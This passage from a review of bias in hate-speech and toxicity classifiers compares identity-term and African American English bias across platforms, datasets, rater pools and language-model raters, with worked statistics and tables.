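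The results for LGBTQ raters also conflict. Being LGBTQ raised the odds of rating a comment toxic by 64% in Kumar and colleagues' study, but by only about 4% in Goyal and colleagues' study. The two studies used different comments and also prepared their raters differently. Goyal and colleagues gave raters a written definition of toxicity and required them to get 75% of the answers right on a screening test that explained their mistakes. Kumar and colleagues were interested in people's own ideas of toxicity and asked raters how they defined it. Training raters probably makes different groups' labels more alike, which could make a dataset seem less dependent on who labeled it than it would with untrained raters.

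Kumar and colleagues combined comments from the three platforms in their main analysis, so it doesn't show whether LGBTQ raters, for example, differed more from other raters on 4chan than on Reddit. Each platform contributed at least 16,000 comments, so the data should be large enough to test this.

They also tested whether a site could adapt Perspective API to each person by changing only the threshold. The best single threshold predicted with 37% accuracy whether people wanted to see a comment. A separate threshold for each person raised accuracy to 68% overall and improved it for about 72% of people. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less. Setting them by age group gave the best result, 44%, while setting them by race slightly reduced accuracy.

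The gain from personal tuning is less impressive than it sounds. With the shared threshold, the classifier was right only 37% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so doing the opposite of what it recommended would have been right 63% of the time. The team had chosen that threshold to maximise the F1 score, not accuracy. Each person had also rated only 20 comments, and the team apparently used the same ones to choose that person's threshold and to test it. A fair test would use different comments.

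### One questionnaire for three platforms

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus comes closer to separating the effect of the platform from the effect of the labelling. For *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) collected comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube between March and August 2019. US crowd workers answered the same questions about comments from all three platforms. They first identified any identity groups that a comment mentioned or targeted. If there were any, they then answered ten questions, ranging from whether the comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide.

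The team combined the answers with a Rasch model, a statistical method first developed for educational tests. In a test, the model separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates how hateful a comment is from how lenient its raters are:

log(p_k ÷ p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the log odds that a rater gives answer k rather than the next milder answer. θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is how extreme the question is, α is the rater's leniency, and τ_k is the difficulty of moving up to answer k.

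For example, when a yes-or-no question has δ and τ both at zero and a comment has θ = 1, a strict rater with α = −1 has log odds of 2 and says yes 88% of the time, while a lenient rater with α = 1 has log odds of 0 and says yes 50% of the time. The comment would need a θ of 3 for the lenient rater to say yes 88% of the time. So if strict raters label one comment and lenient raters give the same answers about another, the model gives the second comment a higher score.

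This works only if the model can distinguish strict raters from raters who happened to get hateful comments. Each rater therefore rated 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a shared reference set. Between 500 and 1,200 people rated each reference comment, which provided a common standard for estimating each rater's leniency.

The resulting score can still contain labelling bias, although Kennedy and colleagues describe it as free of it. The model gives each rater a single leniency value, so it can't represent someone who is strict about insults to Christians and lenient about insults to Muslims. Like a simple average of ratings, it also can't correct a mistake that most raters share, such as misreading a phrase in AAE as hostile. Raters also saw known slurs underlined, with a note that the word might be a slur, which may have raised the scores of comments that reclaim one.

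Even so, the corpus could support a better comparison of platforms than most datasets could. A researcher could choose a cut-off on the hatefulness scale, take the comments below it that mention a given group, and calculate a classifier's false positive rate for that group on each platform. Differences between platforms could not come from different definitions or annotator pools. The researcher would also need to weight the comments back to their natural proportions, because the team oversampled hateful and supportive ones. The result still wouldn't show what members of each community think, because the raters were outsiders who saw comments without the conversation around them.

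Neither Kennedy and colleagues nor two reanalyses from 2026 report identity bias by platform. Kennedy and colleagues did compare hatefulness scores, and found similar distributions on YouTube and Reddit but fewer comments at the hateful end on Twitter. They suggested that their sampling, Twitter's own filtering or raters reading tweets differently could explain the gap.

### Annotator race and language models as raters

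In the first 2026 reanalysis, *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki studied 44,813 annotations of comments that targeted people of colour. They represented each comment's meaning as a set of numbers and tested whether the link between meaning and hate-speech ratings differed between white and non-white annotators.

The link between a comment's language and its rating differed slightly by the annotator's race. The full model explained 66% of the variation in ratings. Letting the link differ by race explained 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the shared pattern and the average difference between the two groups. White annotators seemed to respond more to explicit hostility, and annotators of colour more to remarks that depend on context. These themes are tentative because they changed when the researchers used a different set of word vectors. The analysis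 also treated every annotation as independent, although each person rated many comments, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave the corpus's questionnaire to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They kept the comment scores and question difficulties from the human data and estimated how lenient each model was. All nine were stricter than the median human. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more lenient and so closer to people.

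The team then added the term that the original Rasch model lacks, a separate adjustment for each combination of rater and target group:

log(p_k ÷ p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k − β

A negative β means that a model rates comments about a group as hateful more readily than its general leniency would predict. On 5,990 comments, 82 of the 126 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models rated comments targeting Muslims as hateful more readily than predicted, and most rated comments targeting gay people as hateful less readily. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models generally did so less readily than predicted, and the less capable ones more readily.

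Researchers increasingly use language models to label comments, and labels from these models would differ by target group before anyone trained a classifier on them. Two datasets labelled by different models could also appear to have different identity biases even if both came from the same platform. Newer models may have different patterns, but Sachdeva and Boudol's method would work for them too.

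### Stereotypes and classifier errors

Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, tried to trace bias from people's beliefs through labels to a classifier's mistakes. They asked 857 US adults to rate how warm and how competent they considered eight social groups, then to label 56 disputed posts from Gab about those groups. For each extra point of competence they gave a group on an eight-point scale, people labelled about 3% more posts about that group as hate speech and disagreed less with other raters. Warmth made no significant difference.

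The next two studies used the Gab Hate Corpus, whose 18 annotators had not taken a stereotype survey. The researchers instead estimated stereotypes from word vectors trained on Wikipedia, measuring how close each group's name was to words about warmth and competence. Annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups whose names were farther from those words.

Finally, the team trained a BERT classifier 100 times on random parts of the corpus. It made more false positives and false negatives on posts that mentioned groups with low warmth or competence scores, and the association was about twice as strong for false positives. Errors also varied widely between terms. The classifier wrongly flagged every harmless post containing "bisexual" but hardly any containing "Buddhist".

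The results fit the idea that classifiers learn stereotypes from their raters, but they don't establish it. Nobody measured the beliefs of the people who labelled the training data. People on Gab may also attack some groups more often, and a high share of hateful posts about a group can produce false positives even if every label is correct. The results also only partly match what the theory predicts. In the first study, raters labelled fewer posts as hateful when they considered the group less competent. A classifier that copied them should miss more attacks on such groups and flag fewer harmless posts about them. It did miss more attacks, but it also flagged more harmless posts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that trained annotators behave differently from the public. That is possible, but it would mean that the first study explains less of the third. Since all the posts came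 from Gab, the studies can't show whether the same groups would be affected on another platform.

### Do demographic traits matter if they explain so little?

Most of the evidence suggests, however, that demographic traits explain very little about why individuals disagree. Race accounted for about 1% of the variation in how offensive Sap and colleagues' raters found racist posts, and Ostrowicki and Plisiecki found only a small effect. Kumar and colleagues gained little from tuning thresholds by demographic group. To predict what a particular person will find toxic, it is better to ask them or look at their past ratings than to guess from their race or gender.

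A trait of the raters can explain almost none of the variation in individual votes and still change a classifier, because averaging the votes removes individual differences but keeps the difference between pools of raters. Suppose 45% of one pool and 55% of another would call a certain kind of comment toxic. Knowing which pool a rater belongs to explains only 1% of the variation in votes (0.05² ÷ 0.25). With enough ratings, a classifier trained on the first pool's votes would score these comments at about 0.45, and one trained on the second pool's would score them at about 0.55. At a threshold of 0.5, a site would flag none of them with the first classifier and all of them with the second.

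Such a reversal can only happen to comments near the threshold, and the pools agree on most comments. But Goyal and colleagues found that 71% of comments with strong disagreement mentioned identity groups, compared with about 50% of comments with no disagreement. So a small difference between pools could have little effect on a classifier's overall accuracy but a much larger effect on its false positive gap.

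Two annotator pools matched by race and gender would still differ in their beliefs. In Sap and colleagues' study, beliefs predicted ratings far better than race and gender did, but few datasets record what annotators believe. A comparison between platforms is therefore safer if the same people label comments from both.

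## Bias against mentions of identity groups, compared across platforms

Researchers who compare identity-term bias between sources have mostly used existing datasets, each with its own annotator pool. Some held other factors constant, such as the list of identity terms or the test sentences. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2022 and uses BERT or similar models.

### Gab and Stormfront classifiers on newspaper text

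Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained separate classifiers on posts from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, and sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Annotators had labelled both sets for hate under similar guidelines. The researchers then ran the classifiers on New York Times text that named identity groups. They counted every flag as a false positive because they assumed the text contained no hate speech outside quotations. For example, a BERT classifier flagged a passage saying that "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black".

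The team took 25 identity terms, such as "muslim", "jews", "gay" and "women", from the words that best predicted hate on Gab. They tested the Gab classifiers on 12,500 newspaper texts containing these terms. For Stormfront they kept only the ten terms that also predicted hate there, which left 5,000 texts.

They tested BERT and a simpler bag-of-words classifier, whose only input is which words a text contains. They also deleted the identity terms from all the text and retrained each classifier. The rates below for each site's own comments are calculated from the published precision and recall.

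| Classifier | Harmless comments flagged, own site | Newspaper texts flagged | Newspaper texts flagged, terms deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, Gab | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| Bag of words, Stormfront | 14% | 33% | 19% |
| BERT, Gab | 9% | 22% | 10% |
| BERT, Stormfront | 6% | 8% | 8% |

The Gab classifier flagged almost three times as many newspaper texts as the Stormfront classifier when both used BERT, but fewer when both used bag of words. This is partly because some of these classifiers flag more of everything. The ones that flagged the most harmless comments on their own site also flagged the most newspaper texts.

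Deleting the identity terms gives a better idea of how much they matter. This lowered the bag-of-words classifier's false positive rate by about 14 percentage points on both sites, but it lowered BERT's rate by 12 points for Gab and hardly at all for Stormfront. So the bag-of-words classifier learned much the same bias from both sites, while BERT learned it almost entirely from Gab.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiment and found the same pattern. Their BERT classifier for Gab flagged 30% of newspaper texts, and the one for Stormfront flagged 8%. Deleting the identity terms lowered these rates to 16% and 6%.

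Both teams used ten terms for Stormfront and 25 for the other site, and it's hard to tell which site this favours. The ten terms were those most associated with hate on Stormfront, which should make its classifier look worse. But they include "black" and "brown", which are often just colours or surnames in a newspaper. These two words make up a fifth of the shorter list and less than a tenth of the longer one, which could make Stormfront's classifier look better.

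Kennedy and colleagues also estimated how much the Gab BERT classifier relied on each word. They replaced the words around it with plausible alternatives from a language model and measured how much the hate score fell on average when they masked the word itself. Nearly half of the 20 most influential words were slurs, but the list also included "jews", "islam", "mexican", "homosexuality" and "muslim".

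The team's remedy was to penalise this reliance during training:

loss = ordinary classification loss + α Σ φ(w)²

Here φ(w) is the average fall in the score for identity term w, and α sets the size of the penalty. With α = 1, the share of newspaper texts flagged fell from 22% to 10% for Gab and from 8% to 5% for Stormfront, with little change in F1 on either site's own comments. Purohit and colleagues used a weaker penalty (α = 0.1) and found a smaller improvement on Gab, from 30% to 25%. On Stormfront, where there was little bias to remove, their rate rose slightly, from 8% to 9%.

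### Three tests that disagree

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, removed the mismatch in terms. Their main experiment asked whether a reduction in bias transfers, but they also trained ordinary RoBERTa classifiers on Gab and Stormfront for comparison. They used the same 25 terms for both sites and set each threshold where false positives and false negatives were equally common. These are averages over six training runs:

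| Test | Measure | Gab | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's own comments | False positive rate for comments with an identity term, minus the rate for all comments | 46.4 points | 18.1 points |
| Template sentences | Differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, added up | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Newspaper sentences | Share of harmless sentences naming a group that the classifier passes | 72.1% | 73.1% |

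The Gab classifier looks far more biased on Gab comments, somewhat more biased on templates and no more biased on newspaper sentences. The team found the same pattern when they trained on half the data. The three results can all be correct because each test measures something different.

The test on the site's own comments measures what users of that site would experience, so the result also reflects what people write there and how annotators label it.

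The gap also depends on how often people mention the groups, because the rate for all comments includes the comments that mention them. If s is the share of harmless comments that mention a group, then

gap against all comments = (1 − s) × gap against comments that don't mention a group

Zhao and colleagues found at least one of these terms in 21% of Stormfront comments. If the share is similar among harmless comments, the Stormfront gap would be about 23 points when measured against comments without the terms. That would still be half the Gab figure, so this effect wouldn't explain the difference.

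Jin and colleagues warn that the test on a site's own comments is the least reliable because it uses the fewest examples. But even with only 100 relevant posts from each site, the margin of error on the measured 28-point difference would be about 14 points.

The newspaper test gives both classifiers the same sentences, so differences in what people write on each site can't affect it directly. But it has no sentences without identity terms for comparison. Suppose one classifier flags 28% of newspaper sentences that name a group and 5% of those that don't, while another flags 27% and 25%. Their results on this test would be almost the same, although the gap is 23 points for the first and 2 for the second. This could well have happened with Stormfront. Jin and colleagues note that its sentences differ a lot in length from newspaper sentences, and that a classifier trained on half the Stormfront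 data hardly worked on newspaper text.

The newspaper results also varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 7 points for Gab and 10 for Stormfront. The true averages could differ by about 10 points in either direction.

The template test also uses the same sentences for both classifiers, but every sentence contains an identity term, so the test measures how evenly a classifier treats different groups. A classifier that wrongly flagged 40% of harmless sentences about every group would get a perfect score of zero. The Gab classifier's score of 20.0 suggests that it treated some groups much worse than others, and the Stormfront classifier's 11.5 suggests that it was more even. These scores are totals over many terms, so they can't be compared with the 46-point gap.

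The choice of threshold probably explains most of the disagreement with Kennedy and colleagues, whose Stormfront BERT classifier left 92% of newspaper texts unflagged. That classifier flagged only 6% of harmless Stormfront comments but missed 46% of hateful ones. To make those two error rates equal, it would have to flag far more comments, including harmless ones that name a group. The two teams also used different models.

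Training on Gab probably does produce more identity-term bias than training on Stormfront, at least in BERT-like models. Deleting the terms made a large difference only for Gab, and both the template test and the test on the sites' own comments support this conclusion. A better test would add newspaper sentences that don't name any group. Both sites attract many far-right users, so comparing either one with a cooking forum might show much larger differences.

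### A pattern found in four datasets

Zhao and colleagues studied which comments classifiers get wrong. They trained BERT separately on Stormfront sentences, the Waseem and Hovy tweets, the Founta tweets and Wikipedia comments. They then rated comments from 0 (factual) to 1 (full of personal feeling or opinion) using TextBlob, which relies on a list of scored words.

In all four datasets, the comments with identity terms that BERT wrongly flagged had a lower median subjectivity score than those it correctly flagged. A typical false positive, "men and women are segregated in mosques", scored 0, while a correctly flagged comment that called Muslims "filthy" scored 1. Comments without identity terms showed no consistent pattern.

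In the research on identity-term bias, the clearest similarity across sources is that BERT's false positives about identity groups tend to be more factual than the toxic comments it correctly flags. This may reflect a difference between harmless and toxic comments more than the behavior of classifiers. False positives are harmless by definition, so if harmless comments about groups are generally more factual than toxic ones, the pattern would appear even if BERT's false positives were a random sample of the harmless comments. Comparing the false positives with the harmless comments that BERT passed would show whether it is especially likely to flag factual statements.

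TextBlob also makes obvious mistakes, such as giving the highest possible score to a comment that said a piece of land had been the home of Jews for 3,000 years. The researchers checked 80 comments on which TextBlob and a similar tool strongly disagreed, and judged TextBlob more accurate for 77.5% of them.

The four datasets differ much more in how often identity terms appear. At least one of the 25 terms appears in 21% of Stormfront comments, 20% of the Waseem and Hovy tweets, 6% of Wikipedia comments and 4% of the Founta tweets. The two Twitter datasets are almost as far apart as any pair, so the differences have more to do with how researchers collected the comments than with the platform. How often the terms appear also affects how many people a given bias harms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments that name a group, and harmless comments name groups at the rates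 above. For every 1,000 harmless comments, it would wrongly flag about 42 that name a group on Stormfront and 8 in the Founta data.

Zhao and colleagues used the pattern to build a classifier, SS-BERT, which receives the subjectivity score as an extra input whenever a comment contains an identity term. False positives fell from 227 to 214 on the Founta test set and from 750 to 738 on Wikipedia, and stayed at 34 on Stormfront. These counts include comments without identity terms, so they don't show how much identity-term bias changed. F1 improved by at most 1.4 points, which is within the usual variation between training runs.

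In a later version, *Utilizing Subjectivity Level to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxic Comments Classification*, Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2022) added a second measure of subjectivity. It compares a comment with Wikipedia's description of the group the comment mentions, on the theory that factual comments are more like an encyclopedia. This measure worked better than TextBlob on three of the four datasets.

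### Differences in who is attacked

Platforms also differ in which groups their users attack. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, tested how much this matters by training classifiers on hate speech against one group and testing them on hate speech against others. They combined four datasets, with comments from news sites, Reddit, Twitter, YouTube, Gab and Stormfront. For each group, they took equal amounts of hate speech from each dataset and set the share of hateful comments at 30%. The mix of datasets was therefore the same for every group and could not explain any drop in accuracy.

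The drops were large. A classifier trained on hate against Muslims and Arabs had an F1 score of 77 on hate against the same group, but only 28 on hate against LGBTQ+ people. In the opposite direction, the score fell from 72 to 15. The team then combined the groups into broader categories:

| Trained on hate about | F1, race or ethnicity | F1, religion | F1, gender or sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
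| Race or ethnicity | 77 | 74 | 42 |
| Religion | 56 | 79 | 30 |
| Gender or sexuality | 48 | 48 | 71 |

Classifiers trained on racial hate did nearly as well on religious hate, perhaps because people often attack Muslims and Arabs together, or attack Jews as both a religion and a people. Training on racial or religious hate didn't help much with hate about gender or sexuality.

Differences in vocabulary help to explain these results. Identity terms and slurs made up most of the words that distinguished hate against one group from hate against another, and many of the other words were also specific to one group. "Oven" and "gas" were typical of hate against Jews, and "bathroom" of hate against LGBTQ+ people. A classifier can't learn from anti-Muslim posts that a remark about bathrooms may be an attack on transgender people.

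A difference in which groups are targeted can easily look like a platform difference. Suppose a classifier catches 70% of hate against Muslims and 30% of hate against gay people wherever it appears. On a platform where 80% of the hate is against Muslims and 20% is against gay people, it catches 62% overall. On a platform with the opposite mix, it catches 38%. A researcher who saw only the two totals would conclude that the classifier transfers badly, even though its catch rate for each group is the same on both platforms. Real differences in targets can be just as large, as with religious hatred in the random samples of Indian and Kenyan tweets.

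Yoder (2022) argues in *Hating who?* that a classifier trained on a dataset that mostly contains hate against Muslims will probably struggle to detect hate against LGBTQ+ people. It could also wrongly flag comments that mention Muslims, because the dataset would make the word "Muslim" a strong sign of hate. So a classifier from one platform might flag too many comments about Muslims and miss abuse of gay people, while a classifier from another platform did the reverse.

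Yoder and colleagues didn't test this second part, because they reported F1 scores rather than false positive rates for each group. The training data also ranged from about 1,800 comments for Christians to 28,000 for women. They doubted that this difference had much effect, since groups with little data still followed the general pattern. Researchers who compare platforms can avoid most of the problem by reporting both false positive and false negative rates for each group.

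### Missed hate in Portuguese

Some classifiers that work well on similar sources miss nearly all hate against minorities on a new source. In *ToxSyn-PT*, Brito, Dollis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write roughly 50,000 Portuguese sentences about nine groups, including Black people, Muslims and people with disabilities. About half of the sentences were toxic. Three annotators labelled the test set without seeing the intended labels and changed about 6% of the toxicity labels.

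The team trained the same Portuguese version of BERT on ToxSyn-PT and on three social media datasets. They tested each classifier on all four datasets and on a Portuguese translation of ToxiGen, an English set of machine-written statements about minorities.

| Trained on | Toxic posts caught, social media sets | Toxic sentences caught, ToxSyn-PT | Toxic sentences caught, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
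| ToLD-BR (Twitter) | 60–78% | 0.4% | 9% |
| HateBR (Instagram) | 78–89% | 18% | 17% |
| OLID-BR (social media) | 91–95% | 20% | 19% |
| ToxSyn-PT | 17–51% | 94% | 77% |

The social media classifiers worked well on one another's data, even between Twitter and Instagram. Yet the Twitter classifier detected only 10 of the 2,472 toxic sentences in ToxSyn-PT. One likely reason is that the social media datasets contain little hate against minorities. The team counted only 124 posts in ToLD-BR that target a minority group.

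Another likely reason is that ToxSyn-PT sentences are often polite and indirect. One example, about Muslims, is "doesn't their history of conflicts complicate this quest for acceptance?" A classifier trained on swearing and insults could miss that sentence whichever group it was about. The experiment shows that a classifier can miss almost all of one kind of hate, but because both ToxSyn-PT and ToxiGen are machine-written, it doesn't show how often this would happen on a real platform.

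The Twitter classifier flags almost nothing in ToxSyn-PT, so it would look unbiased there if judged only by its false positive gap, even though it gives minorities practically no protection.

The other two social media classifiers may have flagged harmless sentences more often than toxic ones. Brito and colleagues don't report false positive rates, but their F1 and recall figures imply that these classifiers flagged roughly 40% of the harmless sentences in ToxSyn-PT, twice the share of toxic sentences they caught. Almost all of those harmless sentences mention a minority. The result is odd enough that the published scores may contain an error, and they would be worth checking against the original predictions.

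The table compares the five main studies. For Yoder and colleagues, the last two columns compare target groups rather than sources.

| Study | Sources | What was held constant | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | Gab, Stormfront | Type of newspaper text, model designs | Identity terms added about 14 points to the bag-of-words false positive rate | With BERT, they added 12 points for Gab and almost none for Stormfront |
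| Jin and colleagues | Gab, Stormfront | 25 terms, model design, rule for setting the threshold | Accuracy on newspaper sentences, 72% and 73% | Gap on the site's own comments, 46 and 18 points; template score, 20.0 and 11.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Stormfront, two Twitter datasets, Wikipedia | 25 terms, model design, subjectivity tool | False positives with identity terms were less subjective than correctly flagged comments | Share of comments with an identity term, from 4% to 21% |
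| Yoder and colleagues | Four datasets from news sites and social media | Mix of datasets, share of hateful comments, model design | Classifiers did well on the category of hate they were trained on, with F1 of 71 to 79 | F1 fell to between 30 and 74 on other categories |
| Brito and colleagues | Three Portuguese social media datasets, two machine-written ones | Language, model design | Social media classifiers caught 60–95% of toxic social media posts | They caught 0–20% of machine-written hate against minorities |

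## Bias against African American English, compared across datasets

Researchers can search any platform for the same 25 identity terms, but they can't identify comments in African American English (AAE) with a short list of words. Studies of dialect bias therefore use a statistical model to estimate which comments are in AAE, and nearly all use the same one.

### How the model infers dialect

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the model from 59.2 million location-tagged tweets posted in the United States in 2013. They looked up the racial make-up of the census area each tweet came from (typically 600 to 3,000 people) and averaged the figures for each user. The model learned four vocabularies, which roughly correspond to Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods.

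It assigns each word in a tweet to one of these vocabularies. Leaving aside the influence of the tweet's other words, the calculation is roughly:

odds that a word is Black-aligned = neighbourhood odds × (frequency in the Black-aligned vocabulary ÷ frequency in the others)

A tweet's African American English (AAE) score is the share of its words that the model assigns to the Black-aligned vocabulary. "Talmbout" (talking about) is about 810 times as frequent in that vocabulary as in the others. If a user whose neighbourhood is 10% Black writes it, the odds that it comes from the Black-aligned vocabulary are 1/9 × 810, or 90 to 1. A word that is equally common in every vocabulary keeps the neighbourhood odds of 1 to 9. A high score can therefore come from the words or from the neighbourhood, as Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) explain in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*. Text from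 most other datasets has no location, so only the words count.

The model picks up real features of AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", it linked 30 to the Black-aligned vocabulary. Constructions like "I be tripping" were 12 times as common among users with high AAE scores as among white-aligned users. But the model also learned abbreviations and spellings, such as "dwn" and "bxtch", that linguists had not recorded as AAE and may be specific to those online communities. On a site where people write longer or more formal comments, it could miss many AAE speakers.

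The model can also mistake other text for AAE. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran it on a large collection of web pages, and three AAE speakers with a background in linguistics checked 1,054 texts it had classified as AAE. They found AAE features in 45% of the texts scoring between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those scoring above 0.9. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Researchers often keep only texts that score above 0.8 to avoid misclassified texts, but here that would have made the sample worse. Most comments are more like tweets than web pages are, so the model may do better on Gab or Reddit.

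*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, recommends getting dialect labels from people rather than using this kind of estimate. The old tweets are still popular, though, and *How AI Fails* (2025) took its 10,000 AAE test texts from them.

### Labels and errors in two sets of tweets

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) applied the dialect model to the Davidson and Founta datasets and compared each tweet's AAE score with its label.

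| Label | Correlation with AAE score, Davidson | Correlation with AAE score, Founta |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or abusive | 0.420 | 0.355 |
| Hateful | −0.057 | 0.141 |
| Spam | (no such label) | −0.102 |
| None of these | −0.414 | −0.307 |

The team repeated the analysis many times, each time leaving out the tweets that contained a particular word. All the correlations persisted except the one for hateful tweets in the Founta dataset, which fell to 0.047 without tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a", a form that many Black Americans use casually.

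These correlations don't prove that the labels are wrong. Every Davidson tweet contains a term from a list of hate terms, so the AAE tweets there aren't typical of AAE. How researchers collect tweets seems to matter. Perspective API's toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset, but only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets from the 2013 collection. Part of that drop may be because AAE is rare in a random sample.

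Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its errors by dialect:

| Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: calls a tweet offensive when its label is something else | 46% | 9% |
| Founta: calls a tweet abusive when its label is something else | 26% | 4.5% |
| Davidson: calls an offensive or hateful tweet harmless | 1% | 8% |
| Founta: calls an abusive, hateful or spam tweet harmless | 4% | 31% |

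Both classifiers flagged AAE too often and white-aligned English too rarely. But the 46% is not strictly a false positive rate, because "something else" appears to include hate speech, so some of the errors it counts are one kind of abuse labeled as another.

The team also ran the classifiers on tweets without toxicity labels. On average, both classifiers rated AAE tweets about twice as likely to be offensive or abusive as white-aligned tweets. The ratio was about 1.5 when the team compared tweets by Black and white users who had reported their race in a survey. Black users don't always write in AAE, which probably explains the smaller gap. Both comparisons assume that neither group's tweets are really more toxic on average.

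### Telling raters about dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether raters judge AAE tweets differently when they know the dialect. Crowd workers, about three-quarters of them white, rated a sample of 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. Both estimates came from the dialect model. These are the answers for AAE tweets:

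| What raters saw | "Yes, this could offend someone" | "Yes, this offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the effect of dialect on "this offends me".

Besides naming the dialect, the instructions told raters that certain words, including the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE. Some raters may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. So the experiment shows that labels depend on what raters know, but not which labels are right. Ratings from AAE speakers would have helped with that. Datasets from two platforms could therefore differ in dialect bias just because one set of raters received such guidance.

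### Five datasets, one platform

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, extended the comparison to five Twitter datasets. They added two to the three already discussed: a 2016 dataset by Waseem, labeled by feminist and anti-racist activists, and a harassment dataset by Golbeck and colleagues. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each dataset and ran all five classifiers on tweets from the 2013 collection. These tweets came from users whose language was, on average, at least 80% Black-aligned or at least 80% white-aligned.

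| Training data | Predicted class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| | Racism and sexism | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Davidson | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
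| Founta | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

Ratios come from the unrounded percentages. In nine of the eleven rows, the classifier assigned the class more often to Black-aligned tweets. The two exceptions are both for racism, a class the classifiers assigned to very few tweets. Most of the racist tweets in their training data were anti-Muslim, so the classifiers had learned little about words that refer to Black people.

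The test tweets were unlabelled, so these gaps are differences in how often the classifiers flag tweets, not in false positive rates. Black-aligned tweets might contain more words that people would call offensive in any dialect. To check whether this explained the gaps, the team compared only tweets containing the n-word ending in "a", and then only tweets containing "bitch". Most of the gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among the n-word tweets, the Davidson and Founta classifiers labelled more than 99% of both groups' tweets hateful or offensive, so the groups differed almost entirely in which of the two labels their tweets received.

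But these two words can't explain most of the original gap. They appear in at most 4% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.7% of white-aligned ones, a difference of about 3 percentage points. The Davidson classifier flagged 22% of Black-aligned tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones as hateful or offensive, a difference of 14 points. Other words and spellings must account for at least three-quarters of that difference. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may arise partly because the dialect model relies on some of the same words that the classifiers associate with abuse.

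The agreement among the five datasets shows that the bias doesn't depend on one team's labels, but it isn't evidence about Reddit, Gab or news comments. All five datasets come from Twitter, and all five classifiers were tested on the same 2013 tweets, sorted by the same dialect model. The datasets also aren't fully independent, because Waseem relabelled some of Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and the Davidson and Founta datasets both drew on the Hatebase list of hate terms.

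### A different pattern in HateXplain

HateXplain includes posts from a second platform, Gab. *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze, 2022) compared HateXplain's labels with those in the Davidson and Founta datasets. It counted a post as AAE or standard English if the dialect model gave that dialect a score above 0.5.

| Dataset | Dialect | Neutral | Offensive | Hateful |
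|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (Twitter) | AAE | 3% | 93% | 4% |
| | Standard English | 52% | 41% | 8% |
| Founta (Twitter) | AAE | 13% | 69% | 18% |
| | Standard English | 81% | 15% | 5% |
| HateXplain (Twitter and Gab) | AAE | 46% | 39% | 15% |
| | Standard English | 38% | 27% | 35% |

In the Founta dataset, raters gave AAE tweets each of the two harmful labels more often. In HateXplain, AAE posts were more likely to be labeled neutral or offensive and much less likely to be labeled hateful. AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset were also labeled offensive more often and hateful less often, so only the higher rate of neutral labels distinguishes HateXplain from both Twitter datasets.

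These base rates don't show how often raters were mistaken, but they help to interpret the 46% error rate that Sap and colleagues reported. More than half of the AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset that aren't labelled offensive are labelled hateful, so harmless tweets may be a minority of the tweets used to calculate that rate. The dataset also has only about 550 such AAE tweets, hateful ones included, and Sap and colleagues tested on 15% of the data, or roughly 80 of them.

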